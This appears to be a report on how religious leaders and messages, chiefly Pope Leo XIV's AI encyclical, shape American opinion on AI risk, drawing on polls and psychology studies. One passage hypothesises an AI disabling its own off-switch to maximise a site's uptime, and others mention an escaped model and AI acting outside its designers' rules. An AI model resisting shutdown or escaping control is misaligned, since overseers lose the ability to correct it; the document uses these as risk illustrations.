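These statements have a different kind of authority from an encyclical. A Southern Baptist resolution expresses the opinion of the delegates at one meeting. It does not bind any local church, and many members will never hear of it. But because the delegates come from the churches, a resolution may be better evidence of what committed Southern Baptists already think.

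Some evangelicals have urged others to listen to the pope. In *Read this before being tempted to dismiss the Pope's AI warning*, Sweeting (2026) argues that evangelicals can be too quick to dismiss theology from another tradition. He praises the encyclical's biblical view of humanity and calls a completely unregulated AI future frightening. The title suggests that he expected some readers to reject the warning because it came from the pope.

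Most believers will hear about these documents from someone local, if they hear about them at all. The American Catholic bishops offer study materials on a web page, USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas*, but each priest decides whether to preach on the subject and what to leave out. A local pastor may have an advantage over a distant leader because the congregation knows him, but he may also risk more by raising the subject, since Protestant churchgoers are divided over whether they want sermons on AI.

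### Who likes Pope Leo

*Competing Visions of America at 250* is the best available guide to Pope Leo's standing across religious groups. The Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), a non-profit pollster, interviewed 5,469 American adults for the survey between 1 and 18 May 2026, just before the encyclical appeared. The table gives the share of each group with a favourable view of Leo and, for comparison, of Trump.

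| Group | Respondents | Favourable to Leo | Favourable to Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Catholic | 786 | 75% | 46% |
| Jewish | 103 | 66% | 31% |
| Hispanic Catholic | 329 | 64% | 23% |
| White mainline or other non-evangelical Protestant | 788 | 61% | 48% |
| Other non-Christian religion | 238 | 56% | 13% |
| No religious affiliation | 1,415 | 54% | 21% |
| Black Protestant | 370 | 52% | 13% |
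| Latter-day Saint | 99 | 47% | 44% |
| White evangelical Protestant | 869 | 41% | 67% |
| Hispanic Protestant | 147 | 35% | 37% |
| All adults | 5,469 | 56% | 34% |

The figures for Jews and Latter-day Saints could each be wrong by about 10 points because the samples are small, and PRRI gives no separate figure for Muslims. Even so, Leo is clearly more popular among people with no religion than among white evangelicals. Campaigners who want to reach evangelicals may do better with someone like Moore. Rodriguez leads a Hispanic Christian organisation, so he might reach some Hispanic Protestants, the group that gives the pope his lowest rating.

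A low rating can reflect unfamiliarity as well as dislike. In a poll of 1,604 adults that began four days after the encyclical's release, 55% had a favourable view of Leo, 23% had an unfavourable one and 21% did not know (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). Hispanic Catholics rate him lower than white Catholics do, partly because a smaller share of them know of him. In a Pew survey, 15% of Hispanic Catholics had never heard of him, compared with 4% of white Catholics, and 9% of Hispanic Catholics viewed him unfavourably, compared with 15% of white Catholics (Smith, 2026).

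Views of Pope Leo vary by party as well as religion. PRRI found that 73% of Democrats, 55% of independents and 47% of Republicans had a favourable view of him. The gap was narrower among Catholics, with 79% of Democrats, 73% of independents and 67% of Republicans favourable. Republican Catholics were 20 points more likely than Republicans overall to view him favourably, which is consistent with shared religion offsetting some of the effect of party. But even more Republican Catholics (76%) had a favourable view of Trump.

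That preference could matter when the two men disagree. In April 2026 Leo spoke out against the war with Iran, and Trump attacked him on social media. YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans agreed more with Trump and Vice-President Vance about the war, and only 10% agreed more with the pope. Among Catholics as a whole, 42% agreed more with Leo and 31% with Trump and Vance.

Leo seems to have lost some support among Catholics because of the dispute. According to Smith, the share of Republican Catholics with a favourable view of him fell from 84% in August 2025 to 72% in a survey that started the day after the encyclical's release, while the share with an unfavourable view rose from 6% to 22%. Among Catholic Democrats, favourable views fell only from 89% to 84%. The encyclical probably did not cause the Republican decline, since PRRI had already found a favourable rating of 67% among Republican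 Catholics before its release. The two pollsters group voters differently, so the apparent rise from 67% to 72% doesn't show that the encyclical improved Republicans' views of him.

Smith reports that 85% of Catholics who attend Mass at least weekly view the pope favourably, compared with 73% of those who seldom or never attend. Regular Mass-goers are also the most likely to hear a priest explain the encyclical, so its message may mainly reach Catholics who already trust the pope.

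### What happened after Laudato Si'

In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical that called for urgent action on climate change. Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, compared telephone surveys of Americans from just before and just after its release. They found no general rise in concern about climate change among people who had heard of the encyclical. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics also tended to give the pope less credibility on the subject.

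This looks like backlash, but the evidence isn't conclusive. People who follow political news are more likely to have heard of an encyclical, and they also tend to hold more partisan views. So well-informed conservatives might have been less concerned about the climate than other conservatives even if Francis had written nothing. The credibility finding fits the cross-pressure theory better, because doubting the pope is one way a conservative Catholic could escape the conflict.

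Other researchers were more optimistic. In *The Francis Effect* (2015), Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed the same Americans in spring and autumn 2015 and found that they had become more concerned about global warming, especially the Catholics. About a third of the Catholics said the pope had influenced their views. However, people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and 2015 brought much other climate news, including preparations for the Paris climate conference. Francis also visited the United States that September, so any influence he had may have come from the visit as much as from his encyclical.

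*Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change* (Schuldt, Pearson and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that avoids these problems through random assignment. People who saw a photograph of Francis were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue, and the effect was stronger among Republicans. This counts against the idea that conservatives automatically react badly to a pope. But seeing an issue as moral is a smaller step than supporting a new law, and the participants answered right after seeing the picture.

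Francis's overall popularity among Catholics changed little. According to Pew figures cited by Smith, 86% of American Catholics viewed him favourably in June 2015, 81% in October and 87% in January 2017. The share with a *very* favourable view rose from 52% to 62% between June and October 2015. Conservative Catholics seem to have doubted the pope on climate change without turning against him altogether.

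AI may be an easier subject for a pope than climate change was. By 2015 the American parties had been fighting over climate change for years, so Republican Catholics already knew their party's position. Republicans and Democrats are now about equally concerned about AI, so a Republican Catholic can agree with Leo without disagreeing with other Republican voters. That could change if Trump attacked the encyclical, or if Republicans came to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause. Trump's quarrel with Leo over Iran makes both more likely.

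### Agreement without persuasion

Many Americans agree with what Pope Leo wrote about AI, but this doesn't show that he persuaded them. An Economist/YouGov poll presented two statements that closely follow his encyclical, without naming him. 83% agreed that AI does not feel joy or pain or know from within what love and work mean, and 61% agreed that people can embrace AI so long as they do not abandon their capacity for relationship and love.

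Writing for a Catholic news service, Scanlon (2026) reported these results in *Poll* as the shares of people who agreed with Pope Leo, though most of them probably held these views before he wrote anything. The second statement was also less popular than one that didn't come from the pope, that AI will open up ways of doing things that nobody can yet imagine (65%). Only 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on earth will die. The pope's popular statements are far milder, so their popularity doesn't show that he could persuade the public that AI will cause human extinction.

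In March 2026, two months before the encyclical came out, ACS Technologies (2026), which sells software to churches, surveyed 1,500 Americans, about 315 of them Catholic. The company announced in June that many Catholics "already share" the pope's conviction that AI should serve people and not replace them. If so, the encyclical cannot have caused their agreement.

Comparing Leo's admirers with his critics would not solve the problem, because the two groups differ in their politics and might differ over AI even if neither had heard his views on it. According to PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics*, 70% of Catholics with a favourable view of him want the United States to be a religiously diverse nation, compared with 53% of those with an unfavourable view.

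### What would show that the encyclical changed minds

The most useful evidence would come from surveying the same Catholics and non-Catholics about AI before and after 25 May 2026. Suppose support for strict limits on AI rose from 60% to 66% among Catholics and from 58% to 62% among non-Catholics. The estimated effect of the encyclical on Catholics would be (66 − 60) − (62 − 58) = 2 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of news that affected both groups equally.

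Subtracting the change in non-Catholics' opinion from the change in Catholics' opinion assumes that the two would otherwise have moved in step. Researchers could test this by checking whether they did so in earlier years. But Leo addressed everyone, and if the encyclical changed non-Catholics' minds too, the subtraction would remove part of its effect. And because Leo has talked about AI since he became pope in 2025, a survey from early 2026 would already reflect some of his influence.

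Existing polls could provide a starting point, but many are too small. If Rasmussen repeated its 2025 poll with the same number of Catholics (256), the change in the share concerned about AI would have a margin of error of about 8 points. Pew could measure the change better because it surveys members of a standing panel and had 1,848 Catholics in its survey on the pope. It could compare their answers on AI before and after the encyclical, and see whether the views of weekly Mass-goers changed more than those of Catholics who don't go to Mass.

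A randomized experiment could isolate the pope's own influence. Researchers would show everyone the same paragraph from the encyclical, tell half of them who wrote it, and then ask about a specific policy, such as requiring independent safety tests. The difference between the halves would be the effect of his name. If Pew's 1,848 Catholics were split into two groups of 924, the effect would have to be about 6.5 points to have an 80% chance of detection (the square root of 3.92/924, from the sample-size formula given earlier). If papal endorsements typically move opinion by 1 point, the experiment would probably miss it. Testing whether Leo's name raises support among Democrats and lowers it among Republicans would take a larger sample, unless the two reactions were very strong.

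## Messages about human uniqueness

A trusted speaker can get people to listen to a message about human uniqueness, but the message may still mislead them or go out of date. A listener who hears that machines only imitate people may conclude that machines can't do much harm. The same listener may stop believing the speaker when a machine does something that only people were supposed to be able to do.

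Theologians have explained the image of God in three main ways, and each gives a different version of the message:

- Capacity: God gave humans an ability that nothing else on earth has, such as reason, creativity or moral judgment.
- Relationship: God made humans to live in love with him and with one another.
- Role: God gave humans a task, usually that of governing the earth on his behalf.

Believers often also say that God gives every person the same worth, whatever they can do. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that human worth comes from capacities such as reason. If it did, a newborn baby or a person with advanced dementia would seem to have less worth than a healthy adult.

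### Which version each source uses

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV uses several versions of the message that humans are unique. The version in paragraph 50 is about relationship and status. He writes that God creates every person for communion with him, with others and with creation, and that human dignity is a gift that doesn't depend on anyone's abilities, wealth or choices.

In paragraph 99, Leo writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence", though they often surpass humans in speed and computing power. He says they have no experiences or body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. He adds that they have no moral conscience, since they do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences.

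The 2019 evangelical statement of principles, written when Siri and Alexa were the familiar examples of AI, bases human uniqueness mainly on status rather than capacities. The signatories affirmed that God made each human being in his image "with intrinsic and equal worth, dignity, and moral agency", as the Biblical Recorder reported. Of these, only moral agency is a capacity. According to Christianity Today (2019), about 65 evangelical leaders endorsed the statement at first, including the president of the Southern Baptist Convention and the magazine's editor.

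These evangelicals used human uniqueness to reassure people. The Christian Post quotes their view that Christians must not fear any technological development, because God is sovereign over history and "nothing will ever supplant the image of God". A campaigner who uses the same doctrine to raise alarm about AI is asking evangelicals to draw nearly the opposite lesson.

*Image and Artifact*, a Protestant statement on AI, combines a claim about human status with a very strong claim about machine capacity. It says that every human has dignity "irrespective of capacity, usefulness, or intelligence" and denies that God's image consists merely in intelligence or the use of language. But it also says that machines have no understanding, consciousness or will, and that no increase in speed or scale could give them any.

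At an Evangelical Fellowship of India webinar in October 2026, the Indian theologian Vinay Samuel similarly argued that an information-processing machine cannot become conscious as humans are (Christian Daily International, *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*). He also argued that toolmaking has been part of God's design for humanity since creation. This second argument is closer to the role version.

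### How each version fares as AI improves

Suppose a pastor said in 2020 that only a being made in God's image could prove a deep new theorem. By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A congregant who believed the pastor now has to revise her beliefs. She could decide that the pastor was wrong about mathematics, that humans are less special than she thought, or that the machine somehow shares in God's image, but none of these conclusions would help the pastor's next sermon on AI.

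The proof weakens paragraph 99 much less, because most of that paragraph is about experience rather than performance. A correct proof doesn't show that the system enjoyed finding it. Leo's statement that AI systems "do not understand what they produce" is easier to challenge. He means that they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom, and no theorem could show otherwise. But a mathematician in the congregation may take "understand" in its everyday sense and think the pope hasn't kept up with AI. Leo seems aware of this risk, since he warns in paragraph 98 that any statement about AI may quickly become outdated.

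Many Americans doubt that humans reason better than AI. YouGov (2026) reports that 43% of adults think AI is worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, while 38% think it is about the same or better. Among adults under 45, more say the same or better (48%) than worse (38%). A youth pastor who says that reason sets humans apart would therefore contradict about half of adults under 45.

Claims about feelings start from a stronger position. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports a May 2024 survey that asked American adults and AI researchers when AI would probably have each of several mental capacities. The table shows what share of each group thought AI probably already had each capacity and what share thought it never would.

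| Capacity | Public: already | Public: never | AI researchers: already | AI researchers: never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 59% | 6% | 40% | 1% |
| Motivation and action | 14% | 27% | 26% | 6% |
| Self-awareness | 11% | 31% | 8% | 14% |
| Free will | 10% | 35% | 10% | 25% |
| Pleasure and pain | 6% | 47% | 11% | 21% |
| Emotions | 5% | 52% | 6% | 26% |

Few people today would disagree with a speaker who says that AI has no emotions. Far fewer would accept that it never will, since about half of the public and three-quarters of the researchers did not rule out the possibility. Because there is no agreed test for feelings, no single discovery is likely to refute the claim, but people might gradually stop believing it as chatbots become more lifelike.

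AI progress doesn't threaten the claims about relationship, role and status in the same way. If God made humans for communion with him, or put them in charge of the earth, that remains true however well a machine does mathematics. If machines took over much of the work of running the earth, a believer could see this as humans abandoning their task rather than as evidence that they never had it.

Evidence about machines can neither weaken nor support the claim that human worth comes from God, so an atheist has no reason to accept it. Speakers can also return to basing worth on a capacity without noticing. In paragraph 126, Leo describes the essence of humanity as "the capacity for relationship and love". If a listener thinks that worth depends on this capacity, an AI companion that seems loving could unsettle her as much as an AI that proves theorems. Paragraph 50 would serve her better because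 it bases a person's worth on God's love for them, not on their ability to love.

### What the 83% agreed to

In The Economist/YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June 2026, 83% of respondents agreed with Leo's claim that AI lacks experience, including 59% who agreed strongly. Another 7% disagreed and 10% were unsure.

The pollsters had shortened Leo's sentence, so respondents didn't see his claims that AI has no body and doesn't mature through relationships. When Scanlon reported the result, she quoted the longer version from the encyclical. The pollsters also didn't ask whether AI has a moral conscience, but in answer to a separate question, 75% of respondents said they do not trust it to make ethical decisions and 7% said they do. People may distrust AI's ethics for other reasons, such as bad experiences with chatbots, but a preacher who says that machines have no conscience is unlikely to meet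 much resistance.

News coverage also changed the meaning of the second statement adapted from the encyclical. Scanlon described the 61% who agreed with it as supporting good uses of AI so long as "unique human dignity is protected". The statement in the poll called the capacity for relationship and love "the very essence of our humanity" and accepted AI so long as people do not abandon that capacity. It did not mention dignity. Only 24% agreed strongly, and 22% disagreed. Those who disagreed may have found the statement too friendly to AI, or they may define humanity differently. The poll did not measure how many Americans would have agreed with a statement about dignity.

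The pollsters didn't name Leo, so his popularity cannot have raised the 83%. Even if they had named him, the figure would not be evidence that he had persuaded people, since some would have held the view already and others would have agreed out of loyalty to a pope they like.

YouGov also found that people who like the pope and people who dislike him agreed with his statements at similar rates. This is useful to a speaker because it suggests that the idea isn't partisan. Introducing it as the pope's might make it partisan, because he is much less popular among Republicans than among Democrats.

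The published results do not break down the answers by religion. Belief in the image of God is unlikely to explain most of the agreement, because so many people agreed. If 29% of the sample had no religious affiliation, as in the Pew study, at least 41% of the unaffiliated must have agreed even if every affiliated person did (83 − 71 = 12, and 12/29 is 41%). The true figure is probably much higher. An atheist can think that a chatbot feels nothing because it has no nervous system.

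### From "not conscious" to "not dangerous"

The main weakness of these messages as warnings is that a listener can accept every word and feel safer. The reasoning goes like this:

1. AI systems have no consciousness, feelings or will of their own.
2. Only something with consciousness, feelings or will can cause a catastrophe.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot cause a catastrophe.

When a speaker says that AI has no mind, listeners add the assumption, often without noticing, that something without a mind cannot do serious harm. That assumption is false, since a virus has no mind and can kill millions of people. To do harm, an AI system needs the ability and the opportunity, such as access to a computer network or a laboratory.

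An AI system could resist being turned off without fearing death or wanting freedom. Suppose a system's job is to keep a website online, and it compares plans by predicting how many hours the site will stay up. If its engineers intend to switch it off tomorrow, a plan that leaves the switch alone scores 24 hours, and a plan that disables the switch scores 700. The system picks the second plan because it scores higher. To threaten humanity, the system would need far greater abilities and people would have to fail to stop it, but it still wouldn't need to feel anything.

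Someone might reply that the most dangerous abilities could depend on consciousness. Many Americans think some difficult jobs require it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked which tasks an AI could do as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience, meaning it perceives and feels from its own point of view. Leaving out those who didn't know, 73% of the public said this of working as a therapist, 65% of being a fair judge and 62% of writing a complex book. Among AI researchers, the figures were 46%, 35% and 37%.

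Far fewer members of the public thought an AI would need conscious experience to run a political campaign (35%) or develop a scientific theory (33%), abilities that seem more relevant to a loss of control. The reply also fails once a machine can do the task. Either the task didn't require consciousness or the machine is conscious, and in both cases the machine has the dangerous ability.

Still, in the same survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. People who agree can still think that unconscious AI is very dangerous. But when a preacher tells them that AI will never be conscious, many of them will take this to mean that AI will be less dangerous than it could have been.

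Many people believe that AI has no feelings but are still concerned about it. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 83% agreed that AI has no feelings and 65% said it was advancing too quickly, so at least 48% of the sample must have held both views. By the same arithmetic, at least 33% both agreed that AI has no feelings and rejected the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but they may have rejected it for unrelated reasons. No published experiment appears to have tested whether hearing that AI isn't conscious makes people less worried about it.

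Some religious writing could easily lead readers to conclude, wrongly, that an AI system cannot act against its makers' wishes. *Image and Artifact*, for example, states that "A tool does nothing of itself" and names idolatry and deception as the gravest dangers of AI. But it also states that a system's autonomy or opacity does not excuse the people who built it. A preacher could develop that statement into a strong case for safety testing without changing the theology.

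Samuel shows that a speaker can deny machine consciousness and still warn about machines. He said that technology is in danger of ruling the people it was meant to serve, and he cited reports of AI systems acting outside their designers' rules. But he linked those reports to the biblical account of human disobedience, which may confuse his audience. If AI has no will, it cannot choose to disobey as Adam and Eve did, so a listener might decide that the reports are exaggerated.

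### A wording that repairs the message

This invented message has the weakness: "Machines only imitate us. They have no soul, so they can never take our place." The word "only" makes the machines sound feeble, and the second sentence confuses two meanings of "take our place." Even if a machine cannot take a person's place before God, it could still take her job or her say in how the country is run.

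A repaired version might be: "God gave every person a worth that no machine can earn or take away. But a machine can do terrible harm without a soul. The people who build it must show they can control it before they release it."

The first sentence is about human status, so it will still hold after AI's next mathematical proof. The second rejects the false premise before listeners can assume it. The third holds people responsible, which suits audiences who think a tool does nothing by itself. A speaker could also show that the danger is real by mentioning a case such as the escaped OpenAI model that horrified the focus groups in August 2026.

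The expectancy-value model shows what the repair might achieve. The churchgoer in the earlier example was undecided because she thought that strict AI laws would delay medical cures (−1) but also that machines should not rule people (+1). Suppose the first message gives her one new reason to support the laws, that people are worth protecting (+1), and one to oppose them, that mere imitations are harmless (−1). Her answer is then (−1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0, so she remains undecided. If the repaired message adds only the reason in favour, her answer becomes (−1 + 1 + 1)/3, or one third.

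A trial could compare the two wordings, with a third group that reads neither. Researchers should ask participants how capable and how dangerous they think AI is, as well as which laws they support. Otherwise, a message that raised people's sense of human worth and lowered their fear of AI might appear to have no effect.

Speakers can also appeal to human worth without claiming that machines lack something. The word "dehumanizing", which did well in the dial tests, describes what AI does to people and doesn't imply that AI is weak. Speakers don't need to assume that belief in the image of God makes religious people wary of AI, since the evidence for this is thin.

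### Religious support for banning AI that feels

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* provides evidence on how religious people respond to the idea that machines could have subjective experience, which is usually attributed only to humans and animals. The survey covered 825 American adults, recruited online to match the population, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Participants rated how religious they were from 1 to 7.

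Among the public, people who were more religious were more likely to support both immediate regulation of AI with subjective experience and a ban on it. In the whole public sample, 66% wanted regulation now, while 31% wanted a ban and 41% opposed one. Among the AI researchers, 41% wanted regulation now and 66% opposed a ban, and the more religious researchers leaned towards having governments encourage such systems.

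The results for religiosity are tentative. The analysis was exploratory and tested many associations without correcting for the false positives that so many tests produce. Each participant saw only half of the statements about policy and risk, which made the samples smaller. Only 6% of invited researchers took part, so the religious researchers who answered may differ from those who did not.

If the pattern among the public is real, it is somewhat at odds with the view that machines can never be conscious, because someone certain of that would have little reason to ban conscious AI. Religious supporters of a ban may think that conscious AI is possible, or they may object to the attempt whether or not it succeeds. The forecasts offer weak evidence on this question. Religiosity had no significant relation to when members of the public expected AI to have subjective experience, but about half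 of them answered a version of the question that did not let them say "never", which may have hidden a difference.

The survey also cannot show what the supporters of regulation wanted to protect. Some may have feared for humanity and others for the machines, so a campaigner who cites these results as evidence that believers fear an AI takeover would be guessing.

### The objection from AI welfare

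People concerned about AI welfare, meaning any morally important interests AI systems may have, also object to human-uniqueness messages, because nobody knows whether future systems will be able to suffer. If preachers teach as settled fact that these systems cannot suffer, society may create huge numbers of suffering beings and feel no duty towards them. A pope's words could make that mistake harder to correct, because he speaks to more than a billion Catholics.

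*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* found that 67% of the 254 AI researchers surveyed thought that AI systems able to suffer could one day exist. AI welfare advocates can also cite *Magnifica Humanitas*, in which Pope Leo asks pardon for how long the Church took to denounce slavery. His apology shows that he thinks the Church can be badly wrong about who deserves protection.

A defender of the belief that humans bear God's image can answer that human worth doesn't depend on machines being unable to suffer. Most Christians believe that animals feel pain and that cruelty to them is wrong, without believing that animals bear God's image. They could take the same view of a machine that turned out to feel pain. Leo warns that statements about AI date quickly, so at least his claims about present systems may not exclude such a machine in the future. *Image and Artifact* does exclude it, since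 the paper rules out machine consciousness at any scale.

Warnings about catastrophic AI risk can avoid the dispute over whether machines can feel. A speaker might say, "Whether or not a machine can feel, it can do terrible harm, and its makers must be able to stop it." People who worry about AI suffering and people who find the idea absurd could both accept this. This message also guards against the danger that people who come to believe an AI has feelings will hesitate to shut it down when it is doing harm.

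The agreement would not cover everything. A believer who holds that humans alone bear God's image will usually put human lives ahead of machines if the two conflict. A welfare advocate who thinks that some machines could one day matter as much as people will not accept that ranking, however carefully the preacher words the sermon.

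## Messages about hubris and playing God

A hubris message criticizes the people who build AI, so it doesn't depend on what machines can do. A preacher who called AI developers arrogant doesn't have to retract the charge when an AI system proves a famous theorem. The difficulty is explaining what the developers have done wrong. *The view of synthetic biology in the field of ethics*, a 2024 review, warns that people who talk about "playing God" may not state the moral principle behind the charge.

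### Four charges in one phrase

People who accuse AI developers of playing God may mean any of four things.

| Charge | What it means for AI | Can a secular listener accept it? | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a role reserved for God | Only God may create a mind | Only as "don't tamper with nature" | Developers stop |
| Acting beyond one's knowledge | Developers cannot predict or control what they are building | Yes | Developers test the system, or wait |
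| Claiming power over others without right | A few companies are deciding everyone's future | Yes | Developers accept outside control |
| Making an idol | People give AI the trust or devotion they owe to God | Partly, as a warning against relying on AI too much | Companies stop promoting AI as an authority, and people stop treating it as one |

Secular critics often use the phrase "playing God", even though it sounds religious. In debates about synthetic biology, they are more likely to use it than theologians are, according to *Public attitudes to potential synthetic cells applications*.

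The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *How to Play the “Playing God” Card*, offers a version that an atheist could use. He starts from the traditional idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. On his account, people play God when they act as if they had those qualities themselves. He proposes three questions about any new technology:

- Could it get out of human control?
- Could it have consequences that nobody foresaw?
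- Could people misuse it?

Each yes strengthens the case for waiting until people understand how the technology could go wrong. Mizrahi applies the questions to autonomous weapons, which could "go rogue" or fall into the hands of hackers. Answering the questions separately also helps identify what needs fixing. If a weapon could escape control but nobody could misuse it, its makers would need better safety engineering more than new laws against abuse.

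### Technologists who talk about building a god

Some people in the technology industry have said that they are building a god, or something close to one. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, founded a church for the worship of AI and filed to register it with the American tax authorities. In 2017 he said that what people are going to create "will effectively be a god" (quoted in Epstein, *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*). The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson said, "We are creating God in the form of superintelligence" (Mind Matters, *Podcast Guest Claims He Won’t Die, Says We’re Creating God With AI* (2025)).

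Elon Musk has used similar language about robots. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026) quotes him as saying of Tesla's humanoid robot, "To Optimus, We Are the Gods". A preacher who quoted only that remark would leave out the one in the headline, which many churchgoers would welcome.

Other executives reject this kind of talk. *AI apocalypse?* (Fauria, 2025) quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as saying that people in the industry discuss building "one true AI" almost as if they think they are creating God. OpenAI's Sam Altman has warned people against treating AI as a religious authority, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Warns Against 'Religious Force' in AI* (2026). A speaker can fairly quote Levandowski or Johnson by name, but would be wrong to attribute their views to every AI company.

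### Babel and the walls of Jerusalem

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV contrasts two building projects from the Bible. The builders of the Tower of Babel share one language and want to make a name for themselves, but God confuses their speech and scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, Jews return from exile to a ruined Jerusalem, and Nehemiah assigns each family a section of the wall to rebuild.

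In paragraph 90, Leo XIV describes Babel as a collective effort that follows "a plan that dominates and ultimately dehumanizes", and Jerusalem as a project of shared responsibility. He returns to the contrast in paragraph 129, saying the real choice is between progress that serves people and progress that subjects them to "the mentality of power". He writes that there will be a new Babel if power grows while human bonds weaken.

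He criticizes Babel's builders mainly for claiming power they have no right to and worshipping the wrong thing. He defines the "Babel syndrome" as an idolatry of profit that sacrifices the weak, together with a uniformity that tries to turn everything into data, even the mystery of the person. He says little here about builders who don't understand what they are making. He directs the warning at everyone, writing in paragraph 130 that the choice between Babel and Jerusalem begins "within each one of us". Engineers in a congregation may accept this more readily than a sermon aimed at them.

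The story of Nehemiah lets a preacher recommend a good way to build as well as condemn a bad one. Before rebuilding Jerusalem's wall, Nehemiah asked the king's permission and inspected the damage, which a preacher could compare to licensing and safety tests. But the Bible says his people finished the wall in 52 days, so the story is a poor argument for building slowly.

The Babel story can support a general call for care, which is how the minister David Wilkinson used it, but it has two weaknesses as a warning about catastrophic AI risk. First, the tower never escapes its builders' control, so the story is about pride and has no parallel to a dangerous machine. Second, God steps in to stop the project. A listener who trusts that God rules over history, as the evangelicals who signed the 2019 statement on AI do, might conclude that he will stop dangerous AI too. A preacher who wants action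 could point out that the Bible contains many disasters that God allowed people to bring on themselves.

### How psychologists measure aversion to playing God

Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, developed a scale to measure how strongly people object to playing God. Participants rate seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), including "playing God is morally wrong" and the view that God should make decisions about life and death. Agreeing that humans should be free to intervene in everything indicates less aversion, so the researchers reverse the score for that statement, turning a 2 into a 5. The final score is the average of the seven, and a higher score means stronger aversion.

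Four of the scale's seven statements mention God, which may make it hard for an atheist to score highly. Another says that a "non-human authority" should govern some domains. The phrase was clear enough in 2019, but an AI enthusiast might now agree with the statement because they want machines in charge. Researchers who use the scale to study AI should probably reword it.

In one study, Waytz and Young asked 365 Americans how much four practices involved playing God and how morally acceptable they were. The more people saw a practice as playing God, the less acceptable they found it. The correlations were −0.45 for genetically modified organisms, −0.43 for vaccinating children, −0.25 for drones that fire missiles autonomously and −0.17 for technologies that contribute to global warming. The association was weaker for drones than for vaccines, although drones are far closer to what AI campaigners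 worry about.

People who scored higher on the scale also wanted to give less money to the US National Science Foundation and more to the Department of Defense. In another study, people with higher scores gave less to a charity developing genetically modified rice to treat vitamin A deficiency, even though the researchers had told them the rice was the better solution. That association was weak, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for politics, religiosity and belief in God.

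Novelty seems to matter too. The researchers described an established scientific procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. On a seven-point scale, 494 participants rated the new procedure as slightly closer to playing God (3.36 versus 3.09) and slightly less acceptable (5.08 versus 5.26). This is awkward for campaigners, because a new method of making AI safer could provoke the same reaction. The researchers found no such difference in playing-God ratings for old and new ways of sentencing drug offenders.

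The final study comes closest to testing a message. Waytz and Young randomly assigned people to write either about a time when they or someone else had played God or about cooking a meal. Everyone then rated 19 scientific practices. Those who had written about playing God found the practices *more* acceptable, by about 0.2 points out of 7.

Many participants recalled harmless examples, such as running a small business, which could have made playing God seem normal and might explain this seemingly surprising result. The researchers also left out people who could not think of an example, and those people may have been the most disturbed by the idea. This exercise is quite different from a sermon that condemns hubris, but the result suggests that a developer might answer such a sermon by reminding people of times when humans "played God" and things turned out well.

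Waytz and Young found aversion to playing God among liberals and conservatives and across the religious spectrum. More religious people were more averse in some of their studies, but other studies found no relation. Religiosity also did not explain why people with more of this aversion disliked new technologies. Later research suggests that the aversion may help to explain why religious Americans see AI as a threat, but campaigners should not assume that only believers feel it.

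The studies don't compare religions. Waytz and Young suggest that a strict reading of the Islamic doctrine of *tawhid*, the oneness of God, would forbid playing God, while Sufism, Islam's mystical tradition, allows people to take on divine traits so that God can act through them. They also cite scholars who think cloning troubles Hindus and Buddhists less because it fits with reincarnation. Nobody seems to have tested these ideas with the scale.

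### Surveys about "meddling with nature"

The nearest evidence from large samples comes from older Pew surveys on human enhancement. In November 2021, Pew asked 5,107 Americans about three technologies. For each one, respondents chose between saying that it is "meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross" and saying that people are always trying to better themselves and this is no different. Pew counted people as highly religious if they attended services at least weekly, prayed daily and said religion was very important in their lives.

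Pew Research Center's *Highly religious Americans more skeptical of human enhancements* (2022) reports that 81% of the highly religious thought computer chips in the brain would be meddling with nature, compared with 50% of the least religious. The highly religious were also less likely to think that editing babies' genes to prevent disease was no different from other ways of bettering ourselves (26%, compared with 64% of the least religious). Among white evangelicals, 72% called gene editing meddling, compared with 57% of Black Protestants and 51% of Catholics. The survey had too few Jews, Muslims, Buddhists or Hindus to report their answers separately.

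The third technology was a robotic suit with built-in AI that would help manual workers lift heavy loads. Only 48% of the highly religious called it meddling with nature. Black Protestants objected most (55%), ahead of white evangelicals (47%). People objected more to changing brains and embryos than to a removable suit with AI in it. Many of them might see nothing unnatural about an AI system in a data centre, however dangerous it was.

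Pew had found a similar pattern in 2016, when 65% of highly religious Americans called brain chips meddling with nature and 64% said the same of gene editing, according to Scientific American's *Americans Are Wary about Body Enhancement Technologies*. Christianity Today reported that 71% of highly committed white evangelicals thought gene editing was meddling, but 27% would want it for their own baby. Both surveys measured attitudes to enhancement before ChatGPT was released, so they cannot show what believers now think of AI.

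### What an accusation of hubris can prove

Hubris can explain why AI developers might ignore warnings. The physicist Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for a pause in AI development, told Fauria that the heads of the four big American AI companies all say the technology is so dangerous "that I have to do it and nobody else". Someone who believes this can treat each new warning as a reason to build faster.

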